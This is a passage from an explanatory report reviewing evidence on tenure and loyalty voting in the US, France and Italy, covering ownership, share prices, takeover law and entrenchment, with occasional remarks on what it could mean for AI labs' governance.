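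The way companies classified their shares could also exaggerate the decline. An investor who moved a long-held share into a broker's name, known as "street name", would have looked like a new owner unless they proved otherwise. By 1993 a discount broker estimated that 75% to 80% of American shares were held in street name and that the percentage was rising. Still, Dallas and Barry also found no meaningful effect on institutional investors' stakes in the companies. If the promise of extra votes had attracted patient funds, some of them should have shown up in those stakes.

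Insiders gained control at first, as critics would predict. The gap between their share of the votes and their share of the equity was smaller than it usually is at dual-class companies, but it let them sell some of their shares without losing control. If nobody else qualifies for the extra votes, a family with ten votes per share can keep a majority of the votes with about 9% of the shares, the same as a founder with ten-vote dual-class shares. Every outside investor who qualifies raises the stake the family needs.

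The families did sell shares, and they also used tenure voting to raise money. Dallas and Barry link it to insiders diversifying their investments and to companies issuing more shares. But the insiders eventually sold enough to lose voting power. Berger and colleagues report that insiders' control had fallen at all twelve companies within ten years, while large outside shareholders' stakes grew.

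At these companies, tenure voting mainly gave existing patient shareholders more power for a while, rather than creating new ones as supporters had wanted. The insiders' power later shrank, although critics had feared it would become permanent. This may have had nothing to do with voting, since families in old companies often sell as ownership passes to heirs who want the money. Without a matched group of family companies that kept one share, one vote, nobody can tell whether tenure voting led families to sell sooner, because selling threatened their control less, or helped them keep control for longer as they sold.

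The most important gap for AI safety is that the study provides little evidence about what managers did with their extra protection. Dallas and Barry considered whether tenure voting might make managers focus more on long-term value and, according to Edelman and colleagues, found no evidence that it did, though twelve companies are too few to rule it out. Giving insiders more votes also did not bring in a group of outside long-term investors who could press managers for that change.

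### Six times the S&P 500

The companies' share prices, however, did extremely well. Dallas and Barry calculate that someone who put money into an index of the twelve companies in 1980 would have had more than six times as much at the end of 2013 as someone who invested in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. That is an advantage of roughly 5.5% a year.

Tenure voting can't have caused all of this outperformance, because the investor who bought in 1980 was buying companies that still had ordinary voting. None of the ten family-controlled companies adopted tenure voting before 1984, and the other two companies adopted it in the 1990s. Berger and colleagues add that the twelve beat the market before they adopted the rule and after they dropped it. If the rule explained their success, their advantage should have appeared or grown when they adopted it and faded when they dropped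 it.

The causation could also run the other way. A family that expects its company to prosper has more reason to protect its control, and outside shareholders are more likely to approve the plan if the company has made them rich. The index also has only twelve companies, so one or two exceptional performers can account for much of the return. Dallas and Barry say it is unclear whether tenure voting contributed, and conclude only that companies should be free to experiment with it.

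The returns do count against the strong claim that tenure voting ruins the companies that adopt it. Outside shareholders did very well even though insiders had extra votes. But again, these may have been good businesses that prospered despite the rule.

### Who kept it and who gave it up

By 2016, seven of the twelve plans had ended. One ended when DuPont bought the seed producer Pioneer Hi-Bred in 1999. The other six companies repealed the rule themselves, five of them between 2003 and 2007 (Milacron, Church & Dwight, Potlatch, Roper and Shaw). Berger and colleagues listed Aflac, Carlisle, J.M. Smucker, Quaker Chemical and Synovus as still using the rule when they wrote. Carlisle appears to have dropped it since, while Aflac counted ten-vote shares as recently as May 2026.

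Companies that repealed the rule mostly said it conflicted with a "basic tenet of corporate democracy", according to Edelman and colleagues. Several also complained about the work involved. Church & Dwight, which makes household products, told shareholders in 2003 that the system was "burdensome" and caused confusion about how many votes each shareholder had. Roper said in 2006 that the rule was impractical to enforce because the company often couldn't tell whether a share had changed owners.

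These explanations are probably sincere but incomplete. The companies knew about street names when they adopted the rule, and one share, one vote was not a new idea in 2003. The insiders' stakes, however, had changed. As insiders sold their shares, the rule protected them less, which fits the later simulation by Edelman and colleagues in which tenure voting does little for managers with small holdings. A board would then be paying to administer the rule, and annoying institutional investors, for little remaining benefit.

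Smucker adjusted the rule as its ownership changed, resetting the waiting period when it acquired other businesses in 2002 and 2008. Boards often had wide discretion over which shares counted as long-term, so the terms an investor relied on when buying could change before the investor received the extra votes.

### The Long-Term Stock Exchange

A new exchange could have avoided having to persuade companies one at a time to adopt tenure voting. Eric Ries, an entrepreneur, founded the Long-Term Stock Exchange (LTSE) to attract companies and investors with long horizons. Its Silicon Valley backers took a plan to the SEC under which every listed company would use tenure voting. Investors choosing an LTSE company would have known about the rule from the start, which might have dealt with the lack of awareness that Dallas and Barry suspected at the twelve companies.

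The Long-Term Stock Exchange (LTSE) opened without requiring tenure-weighted voting. In 2019 it proposed a rule, recorded in the SEC's *Comments on Long-Term Stock Exchange, Inc. (LTSE) Rulemaking*, that instead requires listed companies to develop and publish long-term policies. Each company writes its own policies on five subjects, which LTSE's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists as stakeholders, strategy, pay, the board and shareholders.

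An AI lab listed on LTSE could use these policies to explain how it protects its safety budget or ties executives' pay to that budget. Investors and journalists could then compare its conduct with its promises. But publishing a policy doesn't give any shareholder extra votes, so recent buyers could replace the directors who wrote it as easily as at any other company with one vote per share.

LTSE was still operating and trying to attract companies in 2026. In April it extended the period during which it offers certain products and services for free, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2026). In June it asked to overhaul its rules for market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell shares so that others can trade. In July the SEC gave itself more time to decide on that request, in its *Notice of Designation of a Longer Period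 for Commission Action* (2026). Neither proposal concerned tenure voting, and the only examples of that rule working across a whole stock market are in Europe.

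## What did France's switch to double votes change?

French companies have been able to give long-held shares double votes since 1933, according to Vos. By 2014 more than half of the country's listed companies gave them, but each had to write the rule into its own charter. The Florange Act of 29 March 2014 made double votes the default for companies on the main stock market. Any share registered in the same owner's name for two years would get two votes, unless the company's shareholders opted out by 31 March 2016 with two-thirds of the votes cast. The default is still in force, and French Business Law's *Article L22-10-46* gives its current wording.

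Florange is a steel town in north-eastern France where ArcelorMittal decided in 2012 to close its blast furnaces. François Hollande promised the workers a law during that year's presidential campaign, and two of the Act's three chapters deal with factory closures. The third, on long-term shareholding, contains the double-vote rule. Vos reports that a parliamentary committee justified the rule as a way to give long-term shareholders more say than short-term ones and to secure the power of controlling shareholders, whom it regarded as solid investors with a long commitment. So French lawmakers openly intended some of what critics call entrenchment. Genevieve Helleringer, a law professor who spoke at the 2018 roundtable that Vos recorded, thought the Act also had aims that its sponsors did not publicise, such as protecting French companies from takeovers and letting the state sell shares without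 losing control.

### A natural experiment with a flaw

Studies of voting rules usually compare companies that chose different rules, but such companies tend to differ in other ways too. The Florange Act is the best opportunity so far to avoid this problem, because it changed the rule at the same time for every listed company that had chosen one share, one vote. Researchers can compare these companies before and after the change, using companies that already had double votes as a benchmark.

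The flaw in comparing companies with and without double votes is that companies could refuse them. A company ended up with double votes if shareholders with more than a third of the votes at the meeting wanted them, or if nobody tried to opt out. Companies that switched therefore tended to have a dominant shareholder, often the French state, and companies that refused tended not to. If the two groups fared differently after 2014, the cause could be the double votes or the dominant shareholder.

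Investors also had ten months' warning before the bill became law. Members of parliament introduced it on 15 May 2013, as the law firm Soulier Avocats (2014) notes in *Loi visant à reconquérir l'économie réelle*. Some investors may have bought or sold shares in anticipation, which would make any before-and-after comparison less reliable.

### Most companies refused

*Loyalty Shares with Tenure Voting* (Becht, Kamisarenka and Pajuste, 2020) tracks 104 of the most heavily traded companies on the Paris stock exchange. Before the Act, 59 of them had double votes and 45 had one share, one vote. Of those 45, 31 opted out and 14 switched to double votes. Legrand, an electrical-equipment maker that already had double votes, used the occasion to drop them.

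*Encouraging long-term shareholders* (Belot, Ginglinger and Starks, 2024) found almost the same result in a wider count of over 400 companies. Of the 153 with one share, one vote, 105 kept it and 48 switched to double votes. Only three of the 48 switched because shareholders voted for it. At nine, a vote to opt out fell short of the two-thirds needed, and the other 36 switched without a vote.

Successful opt-out votes were rarely close. Becht and colleagues report the results of 25 at large companies, in which an average of 97.4% of the votes supported keeping one share, one vote. In every case, the board had proposed the opt-out and ISS, a proxy adviser (a firm that advises institutional investors on how to vote), supported it.

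The extra votes go to whoever has held a lot of registered shares for a long time, and at a large company that may not be the managers. A chief executive with a tiny stake gains almost nothing directly from doubling its votes, and may not want to double those of a powerful shareholder. This may explain why boards turned down a rule that critics say protects managers.

The votes that failed were much closer. The table gives the figures that Becht and colleagues collected.

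| Company | Votes for keeping one share, one vote | Turnout | Board's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renault | 60.5% | 72.5% | Keep it |
| Air France-KLM | 56.6% | 58.6% | Keep it |
| Alstom | 52.0% | 61.5% | Keep it |
| Veolia | 51.2% | 56.2% | Switch |
| Vivendi | 50.1% | 59.0% | Switch |
| Orange | 43.3% | 67.2% | Switch |
| Engie | 40.0% | 65.9% | Keep it |

At five of these seven companies, most votes favoured one share, one vote, but the company still got double votes. The other seven large companies that switched never held a vote on opting out. Each had a shareholder with at least a third of the votes, enough to block an opt-out whatever the turnout.

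Before the Act, a shareholder who wanted double votes at a listed company had to win two-thirds of the votes cast. The Act made double votes the default, so the same shareholder only had to stop opponents from winning the two-thirds needed to remove them. Becht and colleagues report that in 11 of the 14 companies that switched, the largest owner had too little voting power to introduce double votes but enough to keep them.

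### What the French state gained

The state was the dominant shareholder at six of the seven companies in the table. The exception was the media group Vivendi, where the businessman Vincent Bolloré owned 14.5% of the shares and campaigned against opting out. Given the turnout, his stake amounted to about a quarter of the votes cast. Almost half of the votes went against the opt-out, so other shareholders must have cast roughly as many of those votes as Bolloré did. Some of them may have believed the argument for long-term ownership, or trusted Bolloré.

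The government bought shares to influence these votes. Emmanuel Macron, then economy minister, ran the policy and argued in speeches that the Act made the state a more powerful shareholder. The state spent €1.23 billion on extra Renault shares to defeat the board's proposal to opt out. It also raised its stake in Air France-KLM to 17.6%. Because many shareholders did not vote, that stake carried about 30% of the votes at the meeting, just short of the third it needed.

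Becht and colleagues calculate that the state's wedge at the companies it controlled rose from 0.69 to 5.7 percentage points. They comment that "France the regulator gave favourable treatment to France, the shareholder". At a company worth €20 billion, buying an extra 5% of the votes on the stock market would cost €1 billion. Among the 104 companies, the number with both state control and double votes rose from three to eleven.

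Helleringer thought the practical effect on the state's influence was limited. In her view, except at Air France-KLM, the state either already had a majority or remained a minority shareholder. A few extra percentage points of votes don't change who appoints the board if the state already had enough votes or still has too few.

Double votes let the state sell more of its shares without losing its power to block charter amendments. Blocking an amendment takes a third of all votes, which under one share, one vote means a third of the shares. If no other shareholder has earned double votes, 20% of the shares is enough, because 20 shares out of 100 would carry 40 of the 120 votes. The state could then sell two-fifths of a one-third stake and still block amendments. If it kept the whole stake, it would have half the votes.

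Private owners could make the same calculation. At the end of 2016, families in control of large companies that had double voting owned an average of 37.4% of the shares and cast 47.6% of the votes. That ten-point gap is small compared with the 41-point gap for a founder who holds half the votes through ten-vote shares, but it brings the average family close to a majority.

The Florange Act could also have forced these owners to make expensive buyout offers. Under French takeover law, a shareholder whose votes pass a certain threshold must offer to buy out everyone else, and double votes can take an owner past that threshold without buying any shares. The Act included temporary relief from this obligation, and Daigre, a legal commentator, explains that a law of August 2015 widened that relief. As a result, other shareholders lost a chance to sell when a dominant owner's power increased.

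### Companies about to list

Companies preparing to go public had an easier choice, because existing owners can write whichever rule they prefer into the charter before selling shares. The asset manager Amundi, for example, rejected double votes with one sentence in its 2015 prospectus. If owners already know which rule suits them, changing the default should not affect their choice.

Becht and colleagues tested this on 122 companies that listed in Paris in the four years before the Act or the four years after. Double votes were used by 26 of the 52 companies that listed before it (50%) and 43 of the 70 that listed afterwards (61%). A difference of that size would appear by chance about one time in five if the Act had no effect, so they conclude the increase is not statistically significant.

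This is weak evidence that the default didn't matter. Adoption rose from 64% to 74% among family-controlled companies and from 38% to 46% among those controlled by venture capital or private equity. Neither increase is statistically significant, but the samples are too small to rule out a real effect. The same researchers' 2018 draft of *Loyalty Shares with Tenure Voting* concluded that the new default did affect listings. At the Brussels roundtable that year, they presented figures showing adoption rising from 36.5% to 53.5%.

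Becht and colleagues also include companies listed on Alternext, a Paris market for smaller companies, in their sample. The new default did not cover these companies because it applied only to what French law calls regulated markets, which excluded Alternext, according to Revue Banque. They still had to opt in after 2014, so including them would make any effect of the default look smaller than it was.

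The clearer result is that families want double votes more than venture capital and private equity funds do. Across the whole period, 70% of family-controlled companies listed with double votes, compared with 43% of companies controlled by these funds. The funds usually plan to sell their shares after the listing, so they gain little from a reward for staying, whereas families expect to keep theirs.

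When the waiting period starts can matter as much as the double-vote rule itself. The car-rental company Europcar, which listed in 2015, started the two years on the day of its listing, so its earlier owners had to wait as long as new shareholders. According to the research that Vos summarises, most companies that adopted double votes also counted the time before the listing, although fewer did so after the Act. Where that earlier time counted, founders could have two votes per share from the first day of trading, while members of the public had one.

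Since June 2024, *Loi n° 2024-537 du 13 juin 2024* (Journal officiel, 2024) has let a company that is listing for the first time create shares with special voting rights for named people, though those shares cannot also earn double votes. This brings France closer to American dual-class shares. *Loyalty Shares and Multiple-Voting Shares*, a legal article on the reform, predicts that double votes will remain more common because the new shares come with restrictive conditions. A French AI lab that listed in Paris could use either double votes or the new shares.

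### Did patient investors arrive?

Becht and colleagues found no sign that switching to double votes led investors to hold their shares for longer. They estimated holding periods from annual turnover, the proportion of a company's shares that change hands in a year. Holding periods did not differ significantly between companies with and without double votes, either before or after the Act. At companies where the state was the dominant shareholder, the average holding period became shorter.

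Turnover is a crude measure because a few rapid traders can dominate it while most owners keep their shares, as Edelman and colleagues noted about American shares. Looking at who the owners are is more informative. Bourveau, Brochet and Garel (2018) did so for 258 French companies in *The Effect of Tenure-Based Voting Rights on Stock Market Attractiveness*. Of these companies, 86 did not have double votes before the Act. Within the two years allowed, 59 of the 86 formally refused them, and the other 27 switched by default.

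Bourveau and colleagues concentrated on foreign institutional investors, which owned about a fifth of the average company. These investors mostly held small stakes, had long horizons and had no national attachment to French companies, so they were the kind of patient outsider the Act was supposed to reward. The researchers compared ownership in 2012 and 2013 with ownership in 2015 and 2016. In their most cautious estimate, the foreign institutions' share fell by 2.2 percentage points at the companies that switched, relative to all the others, or about a tenth of what these investors typically owned.

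Foreign institutions' ownership fell only at companies whose largest shareholder owned at least 20% of the shares, the point at which double votes can give one owner a third of all votes, as calculated above. It did not change at companies without such a large shareholder. Bourveau and colleagues infer that foreign institutions disliked the dominant owner's extra power and did not much value the extra votes they could have earned themselves. They may also have doubted that they would ever get those votes, because it is hard for institutions to register shares in their own names.

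The 2022 version of *The Capital Market Consequences of Tenure-Based Voting Rights* reports, as its main finding on ownership, that long-term foreign institutions reduced their stakes and that insiders and families increased theirs by enough to offset the reduction. Because one group of long-term owners replaced another, such a company might look unchanged by the usual measure of patience, which is how long an owner stays. But foreign funds with small stakes need a company to treat all shareholders well, while a controlling family can also benefit in ways that other shareholders don't.

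Before the Act, companies that switched already had fewer foreign institutional owners than those that refused, and the French government owned more of them. Bourveau and colleagues reduce the effect of these earlier differences by comparing changes in each company's ownership instead of levels. They cannot rule out that foreign funds were losing interest in state-backed companies for other reasons, though the 20% pattern fits their explanation well.

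### The dispute over share prices

The three teams disagree about whether double votes made companies more valuable. Becht and colleagues used Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets in its accounts. The average for their 104 companies was 1.51 both before and after the Act. Companies that switched had a Q about 0.29 lower than similar companies, but the gap was already that large before the Act. Becht and colleagues attribute the low values to state ownership and find no significant effect of double votes.

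Becht and colleagues' estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect. The Q of companies that switched fell by a further 0.06 relative to the others, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 18% of the average company's Q to a gain of about 11%. They also took their second measurement on 4 April 2016, one day after double votes took effect, so it could reflect what investors expected from the new rule but not how owners later used it.

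Bourveau and colleagues followed share prices for longer and found that companies that switched by default had significantly lower stock returns after the Act than companies that refused. This doesn't contradict Becht and colleagues, who may have measured too early. But companies chose whether to refuse, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The group that switched also had only 27 companies, at least in the earlier draft, so a few bad years at an airline or an energy company could pull down its average.

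That draft also reported that the cost of capital, the yearly return investors require for owning the shares, rose by about 1.1% at companies that switched. The increase was concentrated among the companies that had lost foreign owners. A higher cost of capital works against the purpose of the Act because it gives companies a reason to turn down projects that pay late. For example, if the cost of capital rose by 1.1 percentage points from 8%, a profit of €100 in ten years would be worth about €42 today instead of €46.

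Belot and colleagues reached a more favourable view by studying share prices, which fell when companies announced an opt-out and rose when companies announced that they were newly adopting double votes. In the 2019 version of *Encouraging long-term shareholders*, they took the fall as a sign that shareholders liked double votes. Like Berger and colleagues, they suggested that extra votes encourage long-term owners to supervise managers. Supervision is a burden on the owners who do it, but it can benefit every shareholder, including those who never earn the extra votes.

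Becht and colleagues object that the announcements contained little news. Belot and colleagues measured prices around the publication of the shareholder meeting agenda, when most investors could already guess what the company would propose. The agenda usually had 20 to 30 items, some important enough to move the price by themselves. Companies that switched automatically never held a vote, so they had no single day on which investors learned the outcome.

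On the other side, Bourveau and colleagues found that prices rose when shareholders voted to reject double votes, reversing the earlier fall. The same objection weakens this result, because investors can hardly have been surprised by votes that passed with 97% support. Becht and colleagues tried a similar test around the meetings and found nothing significant, but did not consider the result conclusive. *The Value of Corporate Voting Rights* (2018), a separate study of France and Italy, found that share prices did not reflect the voting power that ordinary investors stood to lose. If so, price movements over a few days are weak evidence of how investors judged the rule.

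The shareholder votes are better evidence of what investors wanted than the price movements. Investors who thought double votes would make them richer could vote against opting out of them, and at most companies very few did. Many institutions follow ISS or have a general policy in favour of one share, one vote, so a 97% majority doesn't mean that each of them studied the question. But a majority that large is still hard to reconcile with investors being sorry to lose double votes.

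In the 2024 version, Belot and colleagues make the narrower, more defensible claim that the costs and benefits of double votes vary from company to company. A company whose owners chose double votes when it listed may be well suited to them, and Becht and colleagues found that such companies were worth no less than others. The losses that Bourveau and colleagues report come from companies where the law introduced double votes and a large shareholder kept them.

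### What happened inside the companies

Ownership and share price matter to the case for tenure voting mainly because they might affect how much a company invests for the long term. None of the three teams reports a change in research or investment spending among its main findings. Becht and colleagues studied charters, votes, trading and value. They note that Belot and colleagues confirmed their results on value with return on assets, which is a company's profit divided by its assets. Return on assets is a poor test of long-term focus, since cutting research increases this year's profit and a company that starts to plan further ahead may look less profitable for several years.

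Bourveau and colleagues' third finding was that environmental and social performance got worse at companies that switched by default. This is the closest evidence on managers' decisions. Measures of this performance usually cover things like pollution and the treatment of workers, and can be unreliable because they often depend on what a company chooses to publish. But much of the work in these areas, like safety work at an AI lab, costs money now and mainly benefits people who own no shares.

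The departure of foreign institutions may partly explain why the average fell, if they had been pressing companies on these subjects and the owners who replaced them did not. Managers who answer to one secure shareholder may also worry less about their reputation with everyone else. The companies that switched were a self-selected group, so something other than the votes may have caused the decline. Still, supporters of the Act would have predicted the opposite, especially as the state gained votes at many of these companies, and Becht and colleagues expect a government to care more than private owners about social aims.

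## What did Italy's loyalty shares show?

Italy banned shares with more than one vote until 2014. That year, Fiat Chrysler moved its legal seat to the Netherlands and gave the multiple votes available there as a key reason. Mosca's *Should Shareholders Be Rewarded for Loyalty?* describes the end of the ban as the government's immediate response, intended to stop other companies from leaving. Competition for companies explains the timing of the law better than concern about short-termism does, although European officials had been discussing loyalty shares as a remedy for short-termism.

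The new rule lets a listed company give two votes to a share once its owner has entered it in a special register and kept it for two years. The extra vote passes to heirs. It does not count while a takeover bid is pending, nor does it count towards some minority rights, such as the right to call a meeting.

French companies have double votes by default, but Italian companies must opt in with two-thirds of the votes at a shareholder meeting. A minority large enough to keep double votes in France therefore could not introduce them in Italy. Because every Italian company with double votes chose them, Italy is a worse natural experiment than France but gives clearer evidence of who wants them.

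### Who wanted double votes

Between 2015 and 2019, 49 of the 260 listed companies that Bajo and colleagues studied adopted double votes. Families controlled 45 of the 49, which in this study means that a family was the largest shareholder and owned at least 10%. About 4% of companies adopted the rule in an average year, and family control raised the chance of adoption by 8 to 9 percentage points. The chance was highest where a family member chaired the board or ran the company. It was about five points lower where the owner controlled the company through another listed company, perhaps because those owners needed extra votes less.

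Since 2010, Italian companies have also been able to pay a 10% higher dividend on long-held shares, but only to small shareholders and on no more than 0.5% of the company each. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that no company on the Italian stock exchange has ever done so. Mosca suggests that the conditions were unclear and that investors preferred quick trading profits. Unclear conditions may have put companies off, but a preference for quick profits should have made extra votes unattractive too. A more likely reason that companies adopted extra votes but not the higher dividend is that a controlling family can benefit only from the votes.

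Boards nearly always told shareholders that double votes would encourage long-term ownership. But Mosca found that at 22 of the 39 companies that had adopted double votes by June 2018, one shareholder already held more than half the votes. Recent buyers could not have removed the directors of those companies even without double votes.

### How the proposals passed

At the 43 adopting companies that were already listed, the largest shareholder owned an average of 55.4% of the capital, and 68% of the capital was present at the meeting. The largest shareholder could therefore usually cast about 81% of the votes, well above the two-thirds needed to pass the proposals. If all the largest shareholders voted in favour, about 59% of the other votes were against.

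Much of the opposition came from institutional investors, whose proxy advisers recommended voting no. Mosca argues that the law should have required separate approval from a majority of the minority shareholders, a safeguard that Italy already uses elsewhere. Based on these averages, the typical proposal would have failed under that rule.

Until the end of January 2015, a company could adopt loyalty shares with a simple majority instead of two-thirds of the votes. Campari, Amplifon and Astaldi voted before the deadline, and Bajo and colleagues suggest that they were worried about falling short of two-thirds. Opposition was about three times the usual level, but the votes Bajo and colleagues report would have met the two-thirds requirement at all three companies.

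The insurer Generali had no controlling shareholder. In 2015, according to press reports that Mosca cites, several large non-financial shareholders pressed it to consider loyalty votes, and it surveyed its investors. The main institutional investors objected, and Generali did not adopt the rule. Institutions could not block double votes in this way at companies where a family already had most of the votes.

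### What the families gained

The table shows the largest shareholder's votes if nobody else registers for the extra votes, at Italy's original multiple of 2 and at a multiple of 10.

| Largest shareholder's stake | Votes at a multiple of 2 | Votes at a multiple of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.2% | 52.6% |
| 18% | 30.5% | 68.7% |
| 30% | 46.2% | 81.1% |
| 48% | 64.9% | 90.2% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 90.9% |

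With double votes, half the shares can carry two-thirds of the votes, which is enough in Italy to amend a company's charter or approve a merger. Mosca calculates that at 18 of the 39 companies, the largest shareholder would certainly be able to decide such questions alone after receiving the extra votes. At 12 more it probably would, because the shareholders who take part in meetings hold, on average, only about 70% of a company's capital. Many of these owners could already choose most of the board, so they mainly gained the power to change the company's rules.

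Double votes also let families sell shares without losing control. Bajo and colleagues found that the largest shareholder's average stake fell from about 53% before adoption to about 48% three years after it. If nobody else had registered for double votes, a 48% stake would have carried 65% of the votes, more than the family had before it sold. After allowing for other differences between companies, they put the reduction at about 2.5 percentage points, but this estimate is only weakly significant.

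Mosca found no such selling in June 2018. But at about half the companies, no shareholder had yet completed the two-year wait, so the owners may have sold later. Bajo and colleagues followed them until the end of 2019.

Families often have most of their wealth in one company, so selling some shares reduces their risk. They do not seem to have used double votes to help the company grow. Bajo and colleagues found that adopters were no more likely than other companies to issue new shares or make an acquisition in the following year. This is disappointing for anyone who hopes tenure voting would let an AI lab's founders raise money for research without losing control, because the money from selling existing shares goes to the founder rather than the lab.

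### Why takeover law favours owners who already have control

In Italy, as in France, a shareholder whose votes double may have to make a buyout offer to the other shareholders. The threshold in Italy has generally been 30% of the votes, so a shareholder with 18% of the shares could cross it when their votes doubled. They would then have to make an expensive offer or give up some of the extra votes.

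Italy also limited how quickly a shareholder with 30% to 50% of the votes could gain more without making an offer. Mosca explains that an owner with more than 45% could escape this limit. So the rule discouraged double votes at companies where a medium-sized shareholder might have challenged management, but not at companies with a dominant owner. Of the 38 companies that Mosca sorted by ownership, 29 had a shareholder with more than 45% of the votes.

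The takeover rule is meant to protect small shareholders when control changes hands. Applied to loyalty votes, it also reduces the number of large outsiders who can use those votes to counterbalance a controlling family. Future adopters may face different limits, because a reform in force since 29 April 2026 changes the thresholds for compulsory offers, according to Chambers' *Corporate M&A 2026* (2026).

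### From two votes to ten

Double votes did not stop companies from leaving Italy. Campari was the first Italian company to adopt them, in January 2015, but five years later it moved to the Netherlands, where it could offer up to ten votes per share. Becht reports that Italy then planned to raise its limit from two votes to ten. Italy passed a reform, the Capital Law, in 2024.

The higher limit lets an owner sell many more shares and still hold half the votes, because the smallest stake needed falls from a third of the shares to about 9%. Maria Lucia Passador, a law professor at Bocconi University, writes in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Tenure-Based Voting Regimes Affect Minority Shareholders* that questions remain about how well the new rules will work and how many companies will use them. The evidence from Italy so far concerns double votes, and the effects of ten votes per share could be much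 stronger.

### Institutions voted no and then bought

Bajo and colleagues found that after companies adopted double votes, institutional investors increased their stakes in them by about 2.6 percentage points relative to their stakes in other companies. This estimate is also only weakly significant, but it is in the opposite direction from the French result, where foreign institutions left companies whose dominant owner gained power.

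Institutions voted against double votes but still bought shares in the companies that adopted them, which Bajo and colleagues attribute to the quality of those companies. The median adopter earned a profit of 3.2% of its assets, compared with 1.1% at other companies. A fund that dislikes double votes loses nothing by voting against them, but it would lose money by selling its shares in a good company. Families had also controlled most adopters before the change, so the extra votes took little real influence away from the funds.

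The rise in institutional ownership is poor evidence that institutions came to like tenure voting. Some institutions bought shares that the families were selling. The owners of Technogym, which makes gym equipment, sold 8% of the company directly to institutions in 2017 and another 7% in 2019. Three adopters also joined Italy's main share index, so funds that track the index had to buy their shares. Becht adds that some index providers exclude companies with dual-class shares but accept those with tenure voting, because every investor can in theory earn the extra votes.

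Few institutions registered for the extra votes. Mosca found none among the large shareholders that registered, and attributes this to institutions' short-term outlook. Becht's explanation, that registering is difficult, fits index funds better.

### No clear effect on value

Share prices barely reacted when companies announced double votes. In the three days around the announcement, adopters' shares rose 0.85% more than expected, a difference that could easily be chance. *Controlling enhancing mechanisms loyalty shares and multiple voting shares in Italy* (Croci, 2018) had reported a negative reaction among 37 companies that gave some shares extra votes, but the larger study, which Croci co-wrote, did not find one.

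As in France, such tests are weak because companies often published other financial news at the same time and investors could usually predict the vote.

Bajo and colleagues also tested for an effect on Tobin's Q, the measure of company value used in the French research. Adoption was associated with a fall of 0.03, compared with an average Q of 1.6 among adopters. But the margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.33 to a rise of about 0.26, so double votes could have reduced the average adopter's value by a fifth or raised it by a sixth without the study detecting it.

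### Steadier owners and more cash

Passador's *Loyalty Shares and the Protection of Minority Shareholders* covers 412 listed Italian companies from 2013 to 2022. It reports that trading declined significantly at companies with loyalty shares, which Passador takes as a sign of steadier ownership. In family-controlled companies, however, loyalty shares often served to consolidate control.

Italian companies that adopted loyalty shares had much lower trading volumes than others, mostly because they were smaller rather than because their ownership was steadier. *Game of Votes* (Passador, 2025) reports an average of 7 million shares traded a year for adopters and 41.8 million for other companies. These averages compare two groups, not the same companies before and after adoption. Bajo and colleagues note that none of the 17 largest companies by sales in their sample adopted double votes. When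 they measured trading relative to each company's market value, the medians were almost the same, at 44.6% a year for adopters and 45.3% for the rest. They also found a small decline in trading after adoption, which is better evidence that some owners became more patient.

According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, companies with loyalty shares paid about 14% less in dividends than similar companies without them, and held more cash. Passador's other summary of the research says adopters kept their dividend policies consistent. Both can be true if adopters already paid less before they changed their voting rules.

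Keeping more cash could help a company survive a bad year without cutting long-term projects. Passador warns that extra cash also gives controlling owners more money to use for their own benefit. Bajo and colleagues found that companies that already had more cash were more likely to adopt double votes, so the votes may not have caused the larger cash holdings.

### Does it matter when a company adopts?

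In *Game of Votes*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Passador also argues that companies that adopt loyalty shares early use them to grow, while those that adopt late more often use them to preserve control. Adopters made an average of 0.72 acquisitions, compared with 0.35 for other companies. The link between adoption and acquisitions was strongest in technology and telecoms, and absent or negative in manufacturing.

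These results are weaker evidence about timing than they seem. Passador sorted companies into four groups, from "emerging" to "mature", by their assets, employees, revenue and working capital (roughly, the money available for daily operations) rather than by age. A small company founded a century ago could count as emerging, and an AI lab with billions of dollars in revenue would probably count as mature on its first day on the stock market.

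More than 17% of mature companies adopted loyalty shares, but only about 4.4% of emerging ones did. If a quarter of the 412 companies are emerging, four or five of those adopted the shares, which is too few to show how loyalty shares affect young businesses. Passador describes these adopters as larger, more profitable and more indebted than other emerging companies, so they might have grown faster under any voting rule.

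The link with acquisitions is also short-lived. Passador's estimate implies about 44% more deals in the same year, but the relationship fades in later years. Bajo and colleagues found no significant increase in the year after adoption, which is compatible with a brief burst. Buying another company is not necessarily a long-term investment, and a controlling owner can use acquisitions to build a larger business quickly.

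### Did companies invest more for the long term?

Companies that adopted double votes spent more on buildings and equipment, a median of 2.3% of assets a year compared with 1.5% at other companies. However, Bajo and colleagues combined years before and after adoption and did not test whether spending changed when companies adopted them. Spending on equipment is also a poor guide to spending on safety research, which reduces profit sooner.

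Passador's summaries do not report a rise in research or investment spending either. Lower dividends leave a company with more money to invest, but a company that holds the money as cash has not yet spent it on research.

In *Are loyalty shares an effective antidote against short‐termism?*, Mio, Soerger Zaro and Fasan (2020) provide the most direct Italian test of short-termism. They used earnings management, meaning steps that managers take to make reported profits look better, as a sign of short-termism, and concluded that loyalty shares can be an effective antidote. This is the best support for tenure voting in the Italian research, since managers who feel safe from impatient shareholders should have less reason to manage earnings.

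Less earnings management is still only indirect evidence about investment. Companies can manage earnings by changing accounting assumptions or by cutting useful spending. Only the cuts directly reduce investment, though American finance chiefs much preferred them to accounting changes. Companies with loyalty shares may also have managed their earnings less because a controlling family already protected their executives before the votes doubled.

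## How large a stake do managers need for tenure voting to protect them?

Most owners who gained from double votes in France and Italy already dominated their companies. Founders and executives elsewhere may own much less, especially after their company sells shares to raise money. *Will Tenure Voting Give Corporate Managers Lifetime Tenure?* uses a simulation to estimate how well tenure voting would protect managers with stakes of 30%, 20% and 3%.

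### A simulated fight for the board

In the simulation, a dissatisfied investor (the dissident) owns 10% of a company and runs its own candidates for the board. A 10% stake is close to the average in real contests, and is about as much as a dissident can usually buy before triggering a "poison pill", a defence that heavily dilutes the stake of any unwanted buyer who crosses a set limit.

Small investors own another 10%, and funds own the rest. Edelman and colleagues sort the funds into four groups by whether they hold shares for the long or short term and whether they follow the proxy adviser ISS or decide for themselves. The managers and the long-term funds get three or ten votes per share, and everyone else gets one.

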